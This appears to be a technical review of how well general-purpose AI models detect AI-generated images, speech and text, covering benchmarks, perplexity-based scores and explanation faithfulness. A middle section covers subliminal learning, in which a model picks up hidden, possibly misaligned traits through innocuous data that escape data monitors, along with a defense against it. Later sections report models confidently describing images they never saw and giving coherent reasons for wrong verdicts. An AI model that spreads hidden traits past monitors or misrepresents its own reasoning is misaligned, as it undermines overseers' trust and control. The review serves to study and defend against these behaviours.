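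Gemini correctly identified all five images from Google's generator, Nano Banana Pro, that NewsGuard gave it after removing the visible marks. Google offers a SynthID verification tool in the Gemini app for identifying such images. This success may therefore come from a specialized detector for one company's watermark, and it may not extend to other generators. When NewsGuard asked about the Sora videos, Google said it had announced verification only for content made with its own AI.

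Tests by the British fact-checking charity Full Fact show the difference between perception and search more clearly. In February 2026, Full Fact began asking chatbots about online claims just before it published its own articles on them, and again afterward. It tested Gemini 2.5 Flash, 2.5 Pro and 3.1 Pro, Grok 4 and ChatGPT 5. In the first five months, it recorded 39 major errors, 33 of them before publication.

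In fewer than half of those 33, a model mistook an AI-generated, faked or edited picture or video for a real one. In many of the others, the footage was genuine but the model gave the wrong place or event, for example by describing a fire in Glasgow as one in Tel Aviv. A detector of low-level artifacts could not correct that mistake, because there is no artifact to find. Gemini 3.1 Pro also called genuine footage of a 2020 market fire AI-generated, and repeated the claim after the fact check appeared.

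One fake picture showed a Ryanair plane window through which a passenger had nearly been sucked out. Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini 2.5 Pro all called it real, then corrected themselves once a fact check was online. The picture had not changed, so the correction came from the fact check, not from better perception. With a fake Artemis II image of Earth, Grok and one Gemini model corrected themselves using the fact check, but Gemini 2.5 Flash and 2.5 Pro still called the image real.

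These results are a count of errors, not an error rate. OpenAI objected that Full Fact had used a developer interface instead of the consumer product, and had supplied links to social media posts instead of the image or video files. If a model could not open the file behind a link, its answer is not evidence of how well it perceives artifacts. Google objected that the Gemini models were out of date and said its website consistently debunked the same claims when the company retested them. But the fact checks were already online by then, so the retest can't show how the website would have done without them.

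Search is most useful for public claims that someone has already investigated. A photograph of a damaged parcel or a spoiled meal, like those in SLED-1400, usually has no fact check, so the model has only the picture to go on.

### Speech without training

Tests of synthetic speech often rely on ASVspoof 2019, a collection of genuine recordings and fakes made with speech synthesis or voice conversion. *ALLM4ADD* (Gu, Tao and colleagues, 2025) tested four versions of Qwen-Audio and Qwen2-Audio on the ASVspoof evaluation set, using five ways of asking whether a clip was real. The models' average accuracy was 10–14%.

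About 90% of the clips were fake, and Qwen-Audio-Chat called every clip real however the prompt was worded, so it was right about one time in ten. Its balanced accuracy was 50% and its d′ was zero, so it was no better or worse than guessing at telling real clips from fake ones.

*Investigating the Viability of Employing Multi-modal Large Language Models* (Chuchra, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) tested two open audio models on equal numbers of genuine and fake clips from the same collection. Across three prompts, Qwen2-Audio scored 34–43% and SALMONN scored 45–50%. The researchers excluded answers that were not in the requested format, which may have left unequal numbers of genuine and fake clips, so Qwen2-Audio's low score is not firm evidence that it rated fake clips as more genuine than real ones.

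They also used In-the-Wild, a more varied collection of 19,963 genuine recordings and 11,816 fakes. Qwen2-Audio scored between 51% and 66%, depending on the prompt, and SALMONN between 39% and 54%. Labeling every recording genuine would score 63%. Both models scored lowest on this collection when the prompt described typical signs of fake speech, such as a monotonous tone or clicks.

Newer models also perform poorly. *SEAR* (Wan, Qin and colleagues, 2026) tested six models, including GPT-Audio-1.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, on samples from ASVspoof 2019 and 2021. Gemini's macro-F1, the average of its F1 scores for genuine and fake clips, was 45–52%, and GPT-Audio's was 13–15%.

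On a set that is 90% fake, a judge that ignored the audio and always answered "fake" would get a macro-F1 of about 47%, while one that always answered "genuine" would get about 9%. Gemini scored close to the first and GPT-Audio not far above the second, so the large difference between them may mainly reflect which answer each model favored.

Such a preference affects the equal error rate less. For Qwen2.5-Omni, an older open model in the same study, it was about 36% on both collections, where guessing would give 50%. The model's outputs therefore carried some information about which clips were fake, although its macro-F1 was only 24–25% on the same sets. Wan and colleagues also found that rewording the question could change the equal error rate by up to 15 percentage points, so a result from a single prompt is unreliable.

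### Speech after fine-tuning

Modest training makes a large difference to these models. Gu and colleagues trained Qwen-Audio-Chat to answer the question "Is this audio fake or real?" with one word. For the language model they used LoRA, a method that leaves each large weight matrix W unchanged and learns a small correction to it:

W′ = W + AB

The matrices A and B have far fewer numbers than W, so training takes far fewer computing resources. The researchers also trained the audio encoder in one version and froze it in another. The table compares equal error rates on the ASVspoof 2019 evaluation set after training on all the training clips or one-sixteenth of them.

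| System | All training clips | One-sixteenth |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Audio-Chat, trained encoder | 0.41% | 2.45% |
| Qwen-Audio-Chat, frozen encoder | 1.30% | 3.13% |
| AASIST, a specialized detector | 0.83% | 5.54% |
| Rawformer, a specialized detector | 1.07% | 5.42% |

With only 178 fake and 20 genuine clips for training, the version with a trained encoder still had an equal error rate below 5%.

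In the frozen version, the transcription-trained encoder, Whisper, received no further training, but the language model still learned to separate the clips almost perfectly. The encoder must therefore have preserved most of what distinguishes real from fake speech in this collection, and the model failed to use it before fine-tuning. Training the encoder lowered the error rate further, so the frozen encoder had either lost some useful details or encoded them in a form that was hard to use.

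Chuchra and colleagues had similar results with only 5,160 training clips. SALMONN's accuracy on ASVspoof rose to 98%, the same as the figure they cite for Rawformer, although they tested SALMONN on a smaller, balanced set.

The gains mostly disappeared on recordings from other sources. Gu and colleagues' best model had an equal error rate of 27% on In-the-Wild, compared with 0.41% on ASVspoof. The specialized detectors they trained on the same data did worse, with rates of 31% or more. In Chuchra and colleagues' test, fine-tuned SALMONN reached 66% accuracy on In-the-Wild, about the same as the best older detectors. Qwen2-Audio fell to 36–38% when they trained it with a single prompt. Calling everything fake would score about the same, since 37% of the collection is fake, so fine-tuning had changed the model's answer without making it informative.

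Broader training data may help. In *VeriSpoof*, Xiao and Dang (2026) adapted a small audio model that combined a speech-recognition encoder with a general language model, training about 1% of its 2.85 billion parameters. They trained the stronger version on 20 detection and speech datasets, plus partly faked recordings, and balanced the fakes across 211 sources. With a single threshold for all 14 test sets, its equal error rate was 2.14%, the third best of 28 systems when the researchers added their models to a public leaderboard's results from October 31, 2026.

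## Can a language model find statistical traces in text by reading it?

A language model receives text almost intact. Software splits the text into tokens that can be joined to restore the original, and it does not first shrink the text or summarize it with a separate encoder. Lost input is therefore an unlikely reason for a model's failure to tell AI-written text from human writing. More likely, the model has not learned what separates the two, or it has a readout gap, meaning it represents the difference internally but does not report it in its answer.

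As a language model reads, it assigns a probability to every possible next token, including the one that actually follows. Researchers can calculate a score from these probabilities, or they can simply ask the model whether AI wrote the text. *CrisisFake* (2026), a benchmark for disaster-related social media posts, includes both methods. For the second, it prompts the model to answer "HUMAN" or "AI" and calculates the score as the log-probability of "AI" minus that of "HUMAN". Unlike scores from the first method, which depend on how well the model predicted the post itself, this score depends on what the model predicts after the post.

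### Scoring a text by its probabilities

The log-likelihood of a text with T tokens is the sum of the logarithms of its tokens' probabilities:

log P(x) = Σₜ log P(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

Perplexity turns this sum into an average per token and removes the logarithm:

PPL(x) = exp[ −(1/T) log P(x) ]

Suppose a model gives the four tokens of one passage the probabilities 0.5, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.4. The log-likelihood is −3.22 and the perplexity is 2.2. A second passage, with probabilities of 0.5, 0.1, 0.25 and 0.05, has a log-likelihood of −7.38 and a perplexity of 6.3. A perplexity of 6.3 means the model was about as uncertain as if it were choosing among six equally likely tokens each time.

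Language models tend to pick likely tokens, so their text usually has a lower perplexity than human writing, but perplexity also depends on the subject. *DACTYL* (2025) describes the "capybara problem", named after a request to GPT-4 for a few sentences about a capybara that is an astrophysicist. The words in the reply rarely appear together, so a model that has not seen the request assigns them low probabilities, which raises the perplexity and makes the text look human.

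*Spotting LLMs With Binoculars* (2024) addresses this by dividing the text's surprise by the surprise to be expected at that point. The method, Binoculars, uses two related models with next-token probabilities p and q:

B = [ −(1/T) Σₜ log qₜ(xₜ) ] / [ −(1/T) Σₜ Σᵥ pₜ(v) log qₜ(v) ]

The numerator is the log of the text's perplexity under the second model. The denominator, called cross-perplexity, measures how improbable the first model's predictions are under the second, averaged over every possible token v. A low ratio suggests AI-written text.

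In this example with invented probabilities, both models make the same predictions. After "She put the kettle on the", they give "stove" a probability of 0.8, and "table" and "roof" 0.1 each. The expected surprise is −(0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.1 ln 0.1 + 0.1 ln 0.1) = 0.64. After "The capybara adjusted its", they give ten words a probability of 0.1 each, so the expected surprise is ln 10 = 2.30.

| Next word | Probability | Surprise | Expected surprise | Ratio |
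|---|---|---|---|---|
| "stove" (AI writer) | 0.8 | 0.22 | 0.64 | 0.35 |
| "roof" (human writer) | 0.1 | 2.30 | 0.64 | 3.60 |
| "telescope" (AI writer) | 0.1 | 2.30 | 2.30 | 1.00 |

"Roof" and "telescope" have the same perplexity, but the ratio separates them because "roof" was surprising in a place where the models' predictions implied little surprise. In practice, the top and bottom of the ratio are averages over a whole passage.

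### Prompts against calculations

*Detecting the Machine* (Baidya, Baidya and Chawla, March 2026) compared prompted models with trained and likelihood-based detectors on two collections of answers to questions. HC3 pairs human answers with ChatGPT's, and ELI5 pairs them with Mistral-7B's. The researchers matched human and AI answers to within 20% in length, because AI answers tend to be longer and a detector could otherwise rely on that.

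They prompted seven models in up to three ways: zero-shot, few-shot (with three to five labeled examples) and step by step. For the open models, they calculated the score from the probabilities of "yes" and "no" as the next token. In the step-by-step tests, they combined this with any confidence rating the model gave. GPT-4o-mini rated seven features of the writing and then gave an overall score. The table shows the AUROC on HC3, then on ELI5.

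| Model | Zero-shot | Few-shot | Step by step |
|---|---|---|---|
| TinyLlama-1.1B | 0.57 / 0.51 | 0.62 / 0.59 | not tested |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.52 / 0.52 | 0.48 / 0.63 | not tested |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.69 / 0.66 | 0.46 / 0.50 | 0.64 / 0.78 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.73 / 0.75 | 0.50 / 0.60 | 0.68 / 0.60 |
| Llama-2-13B | 0.81 / 0.81 | 0.67 / 0.64 | 0.88 / 0.90 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.67 / 0.73 | 0.32 / 0.43 | 0.66 / 0.80 |
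| GPT-4o-mini | 0.85 / 0.91 | 0.72 / 0.78 | 0.81 / 0.77 |

Adding examples to the prompt made all five of the larger models worse on both collections. Qwen2.5-14B's AUROC on HC3 fell to 0.32, well below chance. Baidya and colleagues say step-by-step reasoning gave the most consistent gains, but it beat the zero-shot prompt in only four of ten comparisons. The tests were also small. Llama-2-13B judged 30 texts per collection, so an AUROC of 0.88 has a margin of error of roughly ±0.13.

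The wording of the question also mattered. Llama-2-13B tended to answer "no" whatever the text, and its AUROC in an earlier version of the test ranged from 0.36 to 0.71. The researchers then asked whether a human, rather than AI, had written the text, and subtracted the model's average bias toward each answer. Subtracting a constant can't change how a model ranks texts, so the improvement must have come from the new wording or other repairs. The texts and the model were the same, which suggests that at least part of the earlier failure was in the readout.

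The other detectors mostly did better:

| Detector | HC3 | ELI5 |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, trained on the same collection | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| RoBERTa, trained on the other collection | 0.966 | 0.974 |
| Style statistics, trained on the same collection | 1.000 | 0.997 |
| Style statistics, trained on the other collection | 0.904 | 0.863 |
| Perplexity under GPT-2 Small, no training | 0.910 | 0.907 |
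| GPT-4o-mini, zero-shot prompt | 0.847 | 0.909 |

The researchers fine-tuned RoBERTa, a small language encoder, for the task. The style-statistics detector uses more than 60 measurements, including stock phrases and how much perplexity varies from sentence to sentence.

The most relevant result is that a simple perplexity calculation with GPT-2 Small, an old model with 117 million parameters, outperformed the zero-shot answers of every open model in the test. GPT-2 Small has less than a hundredth as many parameters as Qwen2.5-14B. Its median perplexity was 44 for human answers in HC3 and 11 for ChatGPT's. But the benchmark did not calculate perplexity with the models it prompted, which would have been a more direct test of a readout gap.

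Training a detector on one collection and testing it on the other changes both the generator and the source of the text. This made the detectors' thresholds much less reliable but had less effect on how well they ranked AI text above human text. RoBERTa's accuracy fell from 97% on HC3 to 80% on ELI5, but its AUROC was still 0.974. DeBERTa, another trained encoder, had an AUROC of 0.876 after the same change but was only 57% accurate, because it gave most human answers a high AI score.

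Baidya and colleagues then kept HC3's questions and replaced ChatGPT with five other generators. RoBERTa's AUROC stayed between 0.976 and 0.993. With ELI5's questions, DeBERTa scored only 0.50–0.61 whichever of the five wrote the answers, so the researchers consider the change of domain a larger problem than the change of generator. Yet about 69% of HC3's questions come from the same Reddit forum as ELI5's, so differences in how the two datasets were prepared may also have contributed.

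In *C-ReD*, an April 2026 benchmark of Chinese text, Qing, Wu and colleagues also found that prompted models generally failed zero-shot. But the eight models they tested became much more accurate when given either three pairs of human and AI texts or a written description of AI style. Knowing what to look for helped, as it did in the short course on rare fingerprint features. It is unclear why examples helped in this benchmark and hurt in the other. Plain log-likelihood, without any prompt, had an average AUROC of 0.73–0.93 on the five kinds of Chinese text.

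### Frontier models as readers

The strongest prompted model in the March benchmark dates from 2024, and newer ones are far better. *Using LLMs to Detect LLM-Generated Texts* (Yuan, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 1,000 human texts and 15,000 AI texts, 1,000 written by each of the 15 models. Average accuracy rose from 52.0% for models from 2023 and early 2024 to 93.7% for models from 2026. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most accurate, at 99.2%. The oldest models called almost everything human, the middle group more often mistook human texts for AI, and most of the newest made few errors of either kind.

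Baidya and colleagues concluded that a model can't reliably recognize its own writing, because Mistral-7B's AUROC for its own answers was only 0.36–0.54. When Yuan and colleagues tested this, some models had a small advantage on their own texts and others had a small disadvantage, with no general pattern. Gemini 3.1 Pro did worst on its own texts but was still 94% accurate. Mistral-7B's failure is therefore better explained by its weakness as a reader.

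*Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) is the most recent test and covers the strongest models of December 2026. It tested 72 models with the same prompt, without tools or examples. It distinguished who wrote a text's prose from who supplied its ideas, since a person may write up a model's ideas or a model may polish a person's draft. The table shows how often each reader correctly identified who wrote the prose in a sample of 860 documents.

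| Reader | Fully human | Fully AI | AI prose, human ideas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 100% | 96.5% | 81.2% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 99.6% | 98.6% | 79.6% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 99.6% | 96.5% | 78.6% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 98.7% | 95.1% | 61.9% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 85.6% | 89.5% | 53.4% |
| Pangram 4.1, a trained detector | 100% | 96.5% | not scored |

In the same sample, average accuracy on prose was 55% for GPT-4o, 75% for GPT-5.2 and 94% for Claude Fable 5.2. On the full set of 36,427 documents, Gemini 4 Carbon and Pangram, a leading specialized detector, each caught 97% of the fully AI-written texts. Among 9,687 English human texts, Carbon wrongly flagged one and Pangram none. A language model that reads the text can thus do about as well as a leading detector, at least on unedited text. Edited text is harder, partly because some of it contains very little AI writing. In one source,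 the lightest edits changed only about 2% of the words.

Many of these documents were public before the models' training ended, so the models may have memorized some of them. To check, Desai and colleagues tested the models on 200 stories published later. Accuracy was at most 3.4 points lower than on the older fiction. On 1,000 recent news articles, the models' judgments matched Pangram's 93–98% of the time, although nobody knows who wrote those articles.

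Dates in the text were another possible clue. The researchers replaced every year in 190 documents with 2026, and three leading models changed at most four verdicts each, no more than when they answered the same prompt twice. But when Claude Opus 5.5 argued that a date placed a text before language models existed, its accuracy on AI prose with human ideas fell from 80% to 35%.

High accuracy doesn't prove that the models use anything like perplexity. They also identified who had come up with the ideas, which is a judgment about what a text says as well as which words it uses, and Claude Fable 5.2 was right 97% of the time.

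Models also seem to identify a text's source better when their training has included its style. Claude Opus 5.5 named the right company for 98% of texts generated by models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. For texts from the other eight companies, no model named the right company more than 35% of the time, and models usually mistook Moonshot's Kimi K3 for Claude. With human authors, Opus named the writer of 92% of stories by people it said it knew well, but fewer than 2% of texts by people it said it didn't know at all.

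### A statistic that depends on the scoring model

Calculated scores also depend on familiarity in a more exact sense, because perplexity measures a text against one particular model. The score can change completely depending on which model generated the text. In *Beyond Fixed-Context Likelihood*, Tang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested several such methods on three benchmarks in November 2026, using Falcon-7B family models to compute the scores.

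| Method | GEN | DetectRL-X | HART |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-likelihood | 0.43 | 0.56 | 0.76 |
| Binoculars | 0.46 | 0.68 | 0.91 |
| Context Perturbation Discrepancy | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.98 |

The values below 0.5 are averages over generators with opposite results. For texts by GPT-OSS-20B, a model from OpenAI, log-likelihood had an AUROC of 0.03, because Falcon almost always assigned them a lower log-likelihood than human writing, the reverse of the usual pattern. For texts by the larger GPT-OSS-120B, the AUROC was 0.78.

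Tang and colleagues' own method, Context Perturbation Discrepancy, computes each token's probability twice. It finds p from all the preceding text and q from the preceding token alone. For the observed token x, it then calculates

log [p(x)/q(x)] − Σᵥ p(v) log [p(v)/q(v)]

The first term is how much the earlier context raised the token's probability. The second is the increase expected from the model's predictions. The method subtracts the second from the first, totals the differences, and adjusts for how much such gains normally vary. AI-written texts tend to have a higher total. The subtraction matters most, as does dividing by the expected surprise in Binoculars. The method still depends on the scoring model. When Tang and colleagues replaced Falcon-7B with its instruction-tuned version, the AUROC on GEN fell from 0.94 to 0.80.

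Chen, He and colleagues (2025), in *DivScore*, found a similar problem with specialized writing. On one collection of legal texts, Binoculars had an AUROC of 0.98 when DeepSeek-V3 was the generator but 0.38 when it was GPT-4o. They argue that the performance of such a detector rises with

δ = D(P ‖ G) − D(Q ‖ G)

where P is the distribution of human text, G the generator's and Q the scoring model's, and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two distributions differ. A detector works well if its scoring model resembles the generator more closely than human writers do. In law or medicine, a general model may be a poor match for both, which makes δ small or negative.

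### Traits hidden in training data

The most extreme case of a model-dependent signal is subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues first described in 2025 and published in *Nature* in 2026. A "teacher" model with some trait, such as a fondness for owls, generates unrelated data, such as sequences of numbers. A "student" model trained on this data can acquire the same trait. Misaligned behavior can also spread this way. Anyone monitoring training data would need to know whether reading the numbers could reveal the trait.

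Cloud and colleagues looked for signs of the trait by inspecting the data themselves, prompting language models to classify the data, and placing examples in a model's prompt to see whether the trait would appear without training. None of these methods reliably revealed it.

Later experiments support the same conclusion. In *Defence Against the Dark Arts of Distillation*, Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026) used fixed rules and GPT-4.1 to remove every reference to the teacher model's favorite animal. Student models still acquired the preference from lists of names and minerals, answers to commonsense questions, and summaries of news stories, although its strength varied widely. With the summaries, a preference for whales transferred almost every time, but a preference for giraffes never did. GPT-4.1 was asked to find references to the animal, not statistical irregularities, so these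 results are weaker evidence about whether a model can find such traces by reading than Cloud and colleagues' direct attempts.

Transfer generally requires the teacher and student to start from the same base model. A theorem by Cloud and colleagues helps explain why. In a simplified version, both models start with parameters θ, and the teacher's trait corresponds to a small change Δ. For any input, the teacher's output then differs from the student's by about JΔ, where J describes how the base model's output responds to small changes in its parameters. If the student learns by reducing the squared difference between the two outputs, one small training step changes its parameters by ηJᵀJΔ, where η is the step size. Comparing the direction of this step with the teacher's change gives

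Δ · (ηJᵀJΔ) = η‖JΔ‖² ≥ 0

The student therefore never moves away from the teacher, whatever the data are about. This result depends on both models having the same J. A student with a different starting point responds differently to the same numbers and may not move toward the trait.

### Why a reader may find so little

The data can look normal because the signal may lie in small departures from what one specific model would have written. Suppose that after one prompt, the ordinary model picks 4 and 7 equally often, while the teacher picks 4 55% of the time. After another prompt, the teacher favors 7 by the same amount. Over many prompts, both digits are equally common, so a reader who doesn't know how often the ordinary model picks each digit after each prompt has no reason to suspect anything.

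Someone who can run both models can compare their probabilities for each digit. On average, a digit from the teacher adds

0.55 ln(0.55/0.50) + 0.45 ln(0.45/0.50) ≈ 0.005

to the logarithm of the odds that the teacher wrote the data. A thousand such digits add about 5, which multiplies the odds by roughly 150. These figures are invented, but research by Schrodi and colleagues supports the general idea. They traced the effect to tokens for which the teacher and student make different predictions, and it disappeared when they excluded those tokens from training.

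The text in such a case still contains the information, so the limit on later reasoning doesn't rule out detection. But the reader doesn't have the two distributions to compare. A large enough sample of normal output from the same model might serve instead, so the signal is detectable in principle. Without such a sample, a general-purpose model that sees one file of numbers has little basis for detecting it.

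### Finding a trait without knowing what it is

Most proposed defenses against subliminal learning require knowing which trait to look for. In October 2026, Egan and colleagues introduced STIFLE, a method that works without this knowledge and examines how training changes a model's weights instead of looking for the trait in the text. It requires several datasets from the same teacher and trains a separate copy of the base model on each. The trait should change every copy in nearly the same way, while the skills taught should vary between datasets.

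Let Δ̄ be the average weight change and S the matrix that describes how the changes vary between datasets. STIFLE estimates the direction of the trait as

û ∝ S⁻¹Δ̄

which favors directions that are consistent over those that are merely large. Suppose three datasets change the weights by 0.9, 1.2 and 0.9 along the trait's direction, and by 2, 6 and 10 along the direction of some skill. The averages are 1 and 6, so the average change points mainly toward the skill. The variances are 0.02 and 10.7. Dividing each average by its variance gives 50 and 0.56, and the estimate points almost entirely toward the trait.

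Egan and colleagues tested the method on animal preferences in Qwen2.5-7B. They estimated the direction from nine datasets and removed it from a copy of the model trained on a tenth dataset. In the tasks they measured, removing the direction at some strength eliminated the preference without hurting task performance.

To learn what the trait was, the researchers pushed the weights far along the same direction. The model then mentioned the animal even when answering unrelated questions, such as one about the capital of France. Reading becomes useful at this point because the trait is visible in the model's replies. But the method always returns some direction, even if there is no hidden trait, so a person must still interpret the result. The tests used only one base model and one type of trait that the teacher expressed consistently.

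### Is the effect an artifact of LoRA?

All of those tests used LoRA, which trains only a small correction to the weights. In June 2026, Nief, Fu and colleagues argued in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that the effect depends on this method. In their experiments with open models, the effect was strongest when the correction's rank, a measure of its size, was intermediate. It weakened or vanished when the rank was much lower or higher, and disappeared when they trained all the weights.

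The effect also depended on the system prompt, the standing instruction at the start of a conversation. Qwen students that had learned from a wolf-loving teacher mentioned wolves in up to 50% of their answers when the system prompt was the same as in training, at most 20% when it named ChatGPT instead, and 13% when there was none. For two other animals, Nief and colleagues restored most of the effect by applying the learned correction only at the word "Qwen" in the system prompt. They conclude that subliminal learning is a fragile way to pass on behavior.

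Egan and colleagues call the effect a general phenomenon. Their experiments show that it occurs with many kinds of data, but they all used LoRA at a single rank, so they don't show whether it occurs at other ranks or in full training. Some preferences appeared clearly only when the test questions resembled the training data, which agrees with Nief and colleagues' finding about context. The theorem is also compatible with the results from full training, because it gives the direction in which the student moves but not whether the student moves far enough to change its answers.

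The word "artifact" may still be too strong. Cloud and colleagues found their strongest and most consistent effects in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models, which they trained through OpenAI's fine-tuning service. OpenAI doesn't disclose how that service trains models, so outside researchers can't tell whether those effects depend on LoRA.

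## Is a model's explanation evidence that it saw the artifact?

A specialized detector usually returns only a score, while a general-purpose model can also produce an explanation for its verdict. People who have to justify a decision, such as forensic analysts in court, may prefer the general-purpose model for that reason. An explanation is fluent if it reads like an expert's account, coherent if its reasons support the verdict, and grounded if the flaws it describes are really there. For example, the explanation that a voice is synthetic because the speaker never takes a breath is fluent and coherent, but it is grounded only if the recording contains no breaths. Even then, something else may have led to the model's verdict.

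### Describing pictures that are not there

*Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) asked models questions about pictures without supplying any. GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and the other leading models tested confidently described visual details, including license plates and brain nodules, more than 60% of the time on average. When the researchers added instructions common in benchmark prompts, most models did so 90–100% of the time. The models' written reasoning did not differ noticeably from their reasoning about real pictures.

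The results show that a fluent description is no evidence that a model saw anything, although these were not forensic questions and people who want a photograph checked normally attach it. Developers can train much of this behavior away. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) reduced the rate of such answers from 45–88% to 3–18% across ten base models when the image was blank or wrong, but the trained models also declined to answer some valid questions.

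### Coherent reasons for wrong verdicts

In *SARA*, Nguyen, Fleming and Le (2026) studied explanations of synthetic speech. They fine-tuned five open audio models to comment on six aspects of a recording, such as speed, intonation and breathing sounds, and then give a verdict.

To measure their acoustic perception, the models were asked about these aspects in recordings that experts had annotated. The best model, Qwen2-Audio, answered only 49.4% of the questions correctly on average. Yet its verdicts on unaltered ASVspoof 2019 clips were 98.2% accurate. The two figures come from different recordings, but they suggest that the model's verdicts depend mostly on something other than the qualities it describes.

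The other two measures compare the explanation with the verdict, not with the audio. A separate language model reads each comment and labels it as evidence for "real" or "fake". Coherence is the share of comments that agree with the verdict, whether or not the verdict is right. Dissonance is the share of comments that disagree with the verdict in cases where the verdict is wrong.

The researchers then altered the recordings to mislead the models. In the worst case, Gemma-3n misjudged every recording it had previously judged correctly, while its coherence rose from 50.0% to 95.3% and its dissonance was 4.7%. Anyone who judged the model by how well its reasons fitted its verdicts would have trusted it more on the altered recordings, where it was always wrong, than on the originals.

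One group of alterations reversed 47% of correct verdicts and lowered coherence by an average of 14.2 percentage points. The other group reversed more of them (62%) but lowered coherence by only 3.9 points, which was not statistically significant. An explanation that contradicts its verdict is therefore a useful warning, but a coherent one gives little reassurance. Writing explanations also made three of the five models less accurate on unaltered clips, much as step-by-step reasoning worsened Qwen3-VL-8B's performance on squiggles.

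### Are the named flaws really there?

Jiang-Lin, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *TriDF*, compared models' explanations with flaws that people had marked in manipulated media. In one test, they told the models that each item was fake and asked them to list all noticeable artifacts. The table shows the results for images.

| Model | Marked flaws that the model named | Named flaws that nobody had marked | Explanations with at least one unmarked flaw |
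|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 44% | 65% | 98% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 55% | 54% | 98% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 64% | 62% | 99.5% |

More than half of the flaws each model named were ones no annotator had marked. Some may have been real, because annotators can mark only what they notice. A model that correctly described a trace too faint for people to see would lose points. The prompt also stated that the image was fake, which invited models to find flaws.

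Some models correctly identified flaws when told that the images were fake, but misclassified images when they had to judge whether they were real or fake.

Training a model to explain its verdicts can introduce new errors. According to *Unveiling Perceptual Artifacts* (2026), a detector called LEGION described at least one artifact in every image, including real photographs, because its developers had trained it only on fakes. Some of its explanations mentioned hands that were not in the images.

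Asking a model for evidence before its verdict helps only a little. When Chen, Ta and colleagues (2026) did this with InternVL-3.5-8B in *Look Before You Judge*, the model named 14% of the marked flaws, up from 3%, but 99% of its explanations still contained unsupported claims. The 99% fell to 79% when they first used the model's attention to find regions with important fine detail and had it inspect each one separately. Part of this drop came from better verdicts, because the scoring counts an explanation as unsupported whenever the model judges a fake to be real.

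### Can another model judge the explanation?

Checking explanations by hand is slow, so researchers often ask a second model to do it. *Explainable AI-Generated Image Detection RewardBench* (Yang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) tested how well this works. Seven models gave verdicts and explanations for 500 photographs and 500 generated images. People then compared about 3,000 pairs of explanations and chose the first, the second, a tie or "both bad". The same seven models also judged the pairs, choosing from the same four options.

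When people had picked a clear winner, the best judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, agreed with them 88.8% of the time. Two people who judged the same 100 pairs agreed on 98.3% of the pairs where both had picked a winner. When all four answers counted, the two people agreed on only 68.0% of the pairs, and the best model matched the human choice 68.9% of the time. Models are therefore clearly worse than people only in the easier cases.

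Agreement with people also doesn't show that an explanation is true. For four of the models, the table compares detection accuracy with how often people preferred their explanations, excluding ties.

| Model | Correct verdicts | Fakes caught | Comparisons won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79% | 58% | 94% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 75% | 52% | 90% |
| o3 | 89% | 78% | 53% |
| GPT-4o | 92% | 90% | 33% |

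GPT-4o was the most accurate detector, but people usually preferred the other model's explanation to its own. Gemini 2.5 Pro's explanations won almost every comparison, even though it missed 42% of the fakes. The raters had instructions not to reward length for its own sake, and Yang and colleagues say that Gemini's longer answers usually contained better arguments. In a smaller test, explanations from both Gemini models also ranked above those written by people. A judge trained on these preferences may learn to reward thorough explanations even when the verdict is wrong.

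The explanations had some typical errors. One model reported gibberish on a "No Parking" sign but attributed it to someone probably having altered the sign in an otherwise real photograph. Another cited vehicles and pedestrians as proof that a street scene was real, although generated scenes contain them too. A third described the shape of a game controller as realistic and overlooked its missing buttons.

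Kuckreja, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Pixels Don't Lie (But Your Detector Might)*, trained a judge to assess whether explanations match the image. They first confirmed that general-purpose models were weak detectors on their benchmark of 1,000 photographs and 1,000 generated or edited images. Gemini 2.5 Flash caught 34.5% of the fakes and GPT-4o-mini caught 22.7%, while both correctly labeled about 96% of the photographs as real. These rates imply d′ values of about 1.4 and 1.0, so a bias toward answering "real" accounts for part of the failure. Two specialized detectors that write explanations, SIDA and GenBuster++, also did poorly.

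To train the judge, six annotators marked visible flaws, drew boxes around them and described them. GPT-4o-mini turned these notes into reference explanations, and the researchers generated progressively worse versions of each. They then fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-7B to rate the explanations. It picked the better of two explanations 96.2% of the time, and 98.9% of the time on a smaller set that people had checked. The much larger Qwen3-VL-235B scored 99.4% on the checked set without this training.

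However, the judge receives the correct label along with the image, and a user checking an unknown picture doesn't have that label. Knowing the label may also make the task easy. In examples from the supplement to *Pixels Don't Lie (But Your Detector Might)*, the worst explanation of a real photograph calls it fake, and the worst explanation of an edited one calls it authentic. A judge could reject both from the label alone. Running the judge without images would show how often the label is enough.

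The supplement reports that the judge's accuracy stayed between 95.0% and 95.4% after the researchers compressed the images as JPEGs or shrank them by up to half. This stability is useful, but it suggests that the judge relies on visible flaws or the wording of the explanation. If it relied on traces in the finest detail, these changes should have made it much less accurate.

### What a person can check

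The best argument for explanations is that a person can check some of them. Kuckreja and colleagues gave their annotators a list of 14 checks, each with examples of a pass and a fail. The checks include whether shadows point the same way, letters are legible and a hand has five fingers. If a model's explanation is that the lettering on a sign is gibberish, anyone can look at the sign, whereas a detector's score of 0.9 gives them nothing similar to check.

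Such a flaw is evidence about the picture regardless of how the model came to mention it. A hand with six fingers is suspicious even if the model guessed it was there and based its verdict on something else. How the model reached its verdict may not matter to a reviewer who only needs a list of places to look.

This benefit is smaller when the verdict is "real". A reviewer can quickly confirm or reject one alleged flaw, but has to search the whole picture to confirm that there are none. Since many general-purpose models tend to answer "real", their explanations are hardest to check for the verdict on which they make most of their errors.

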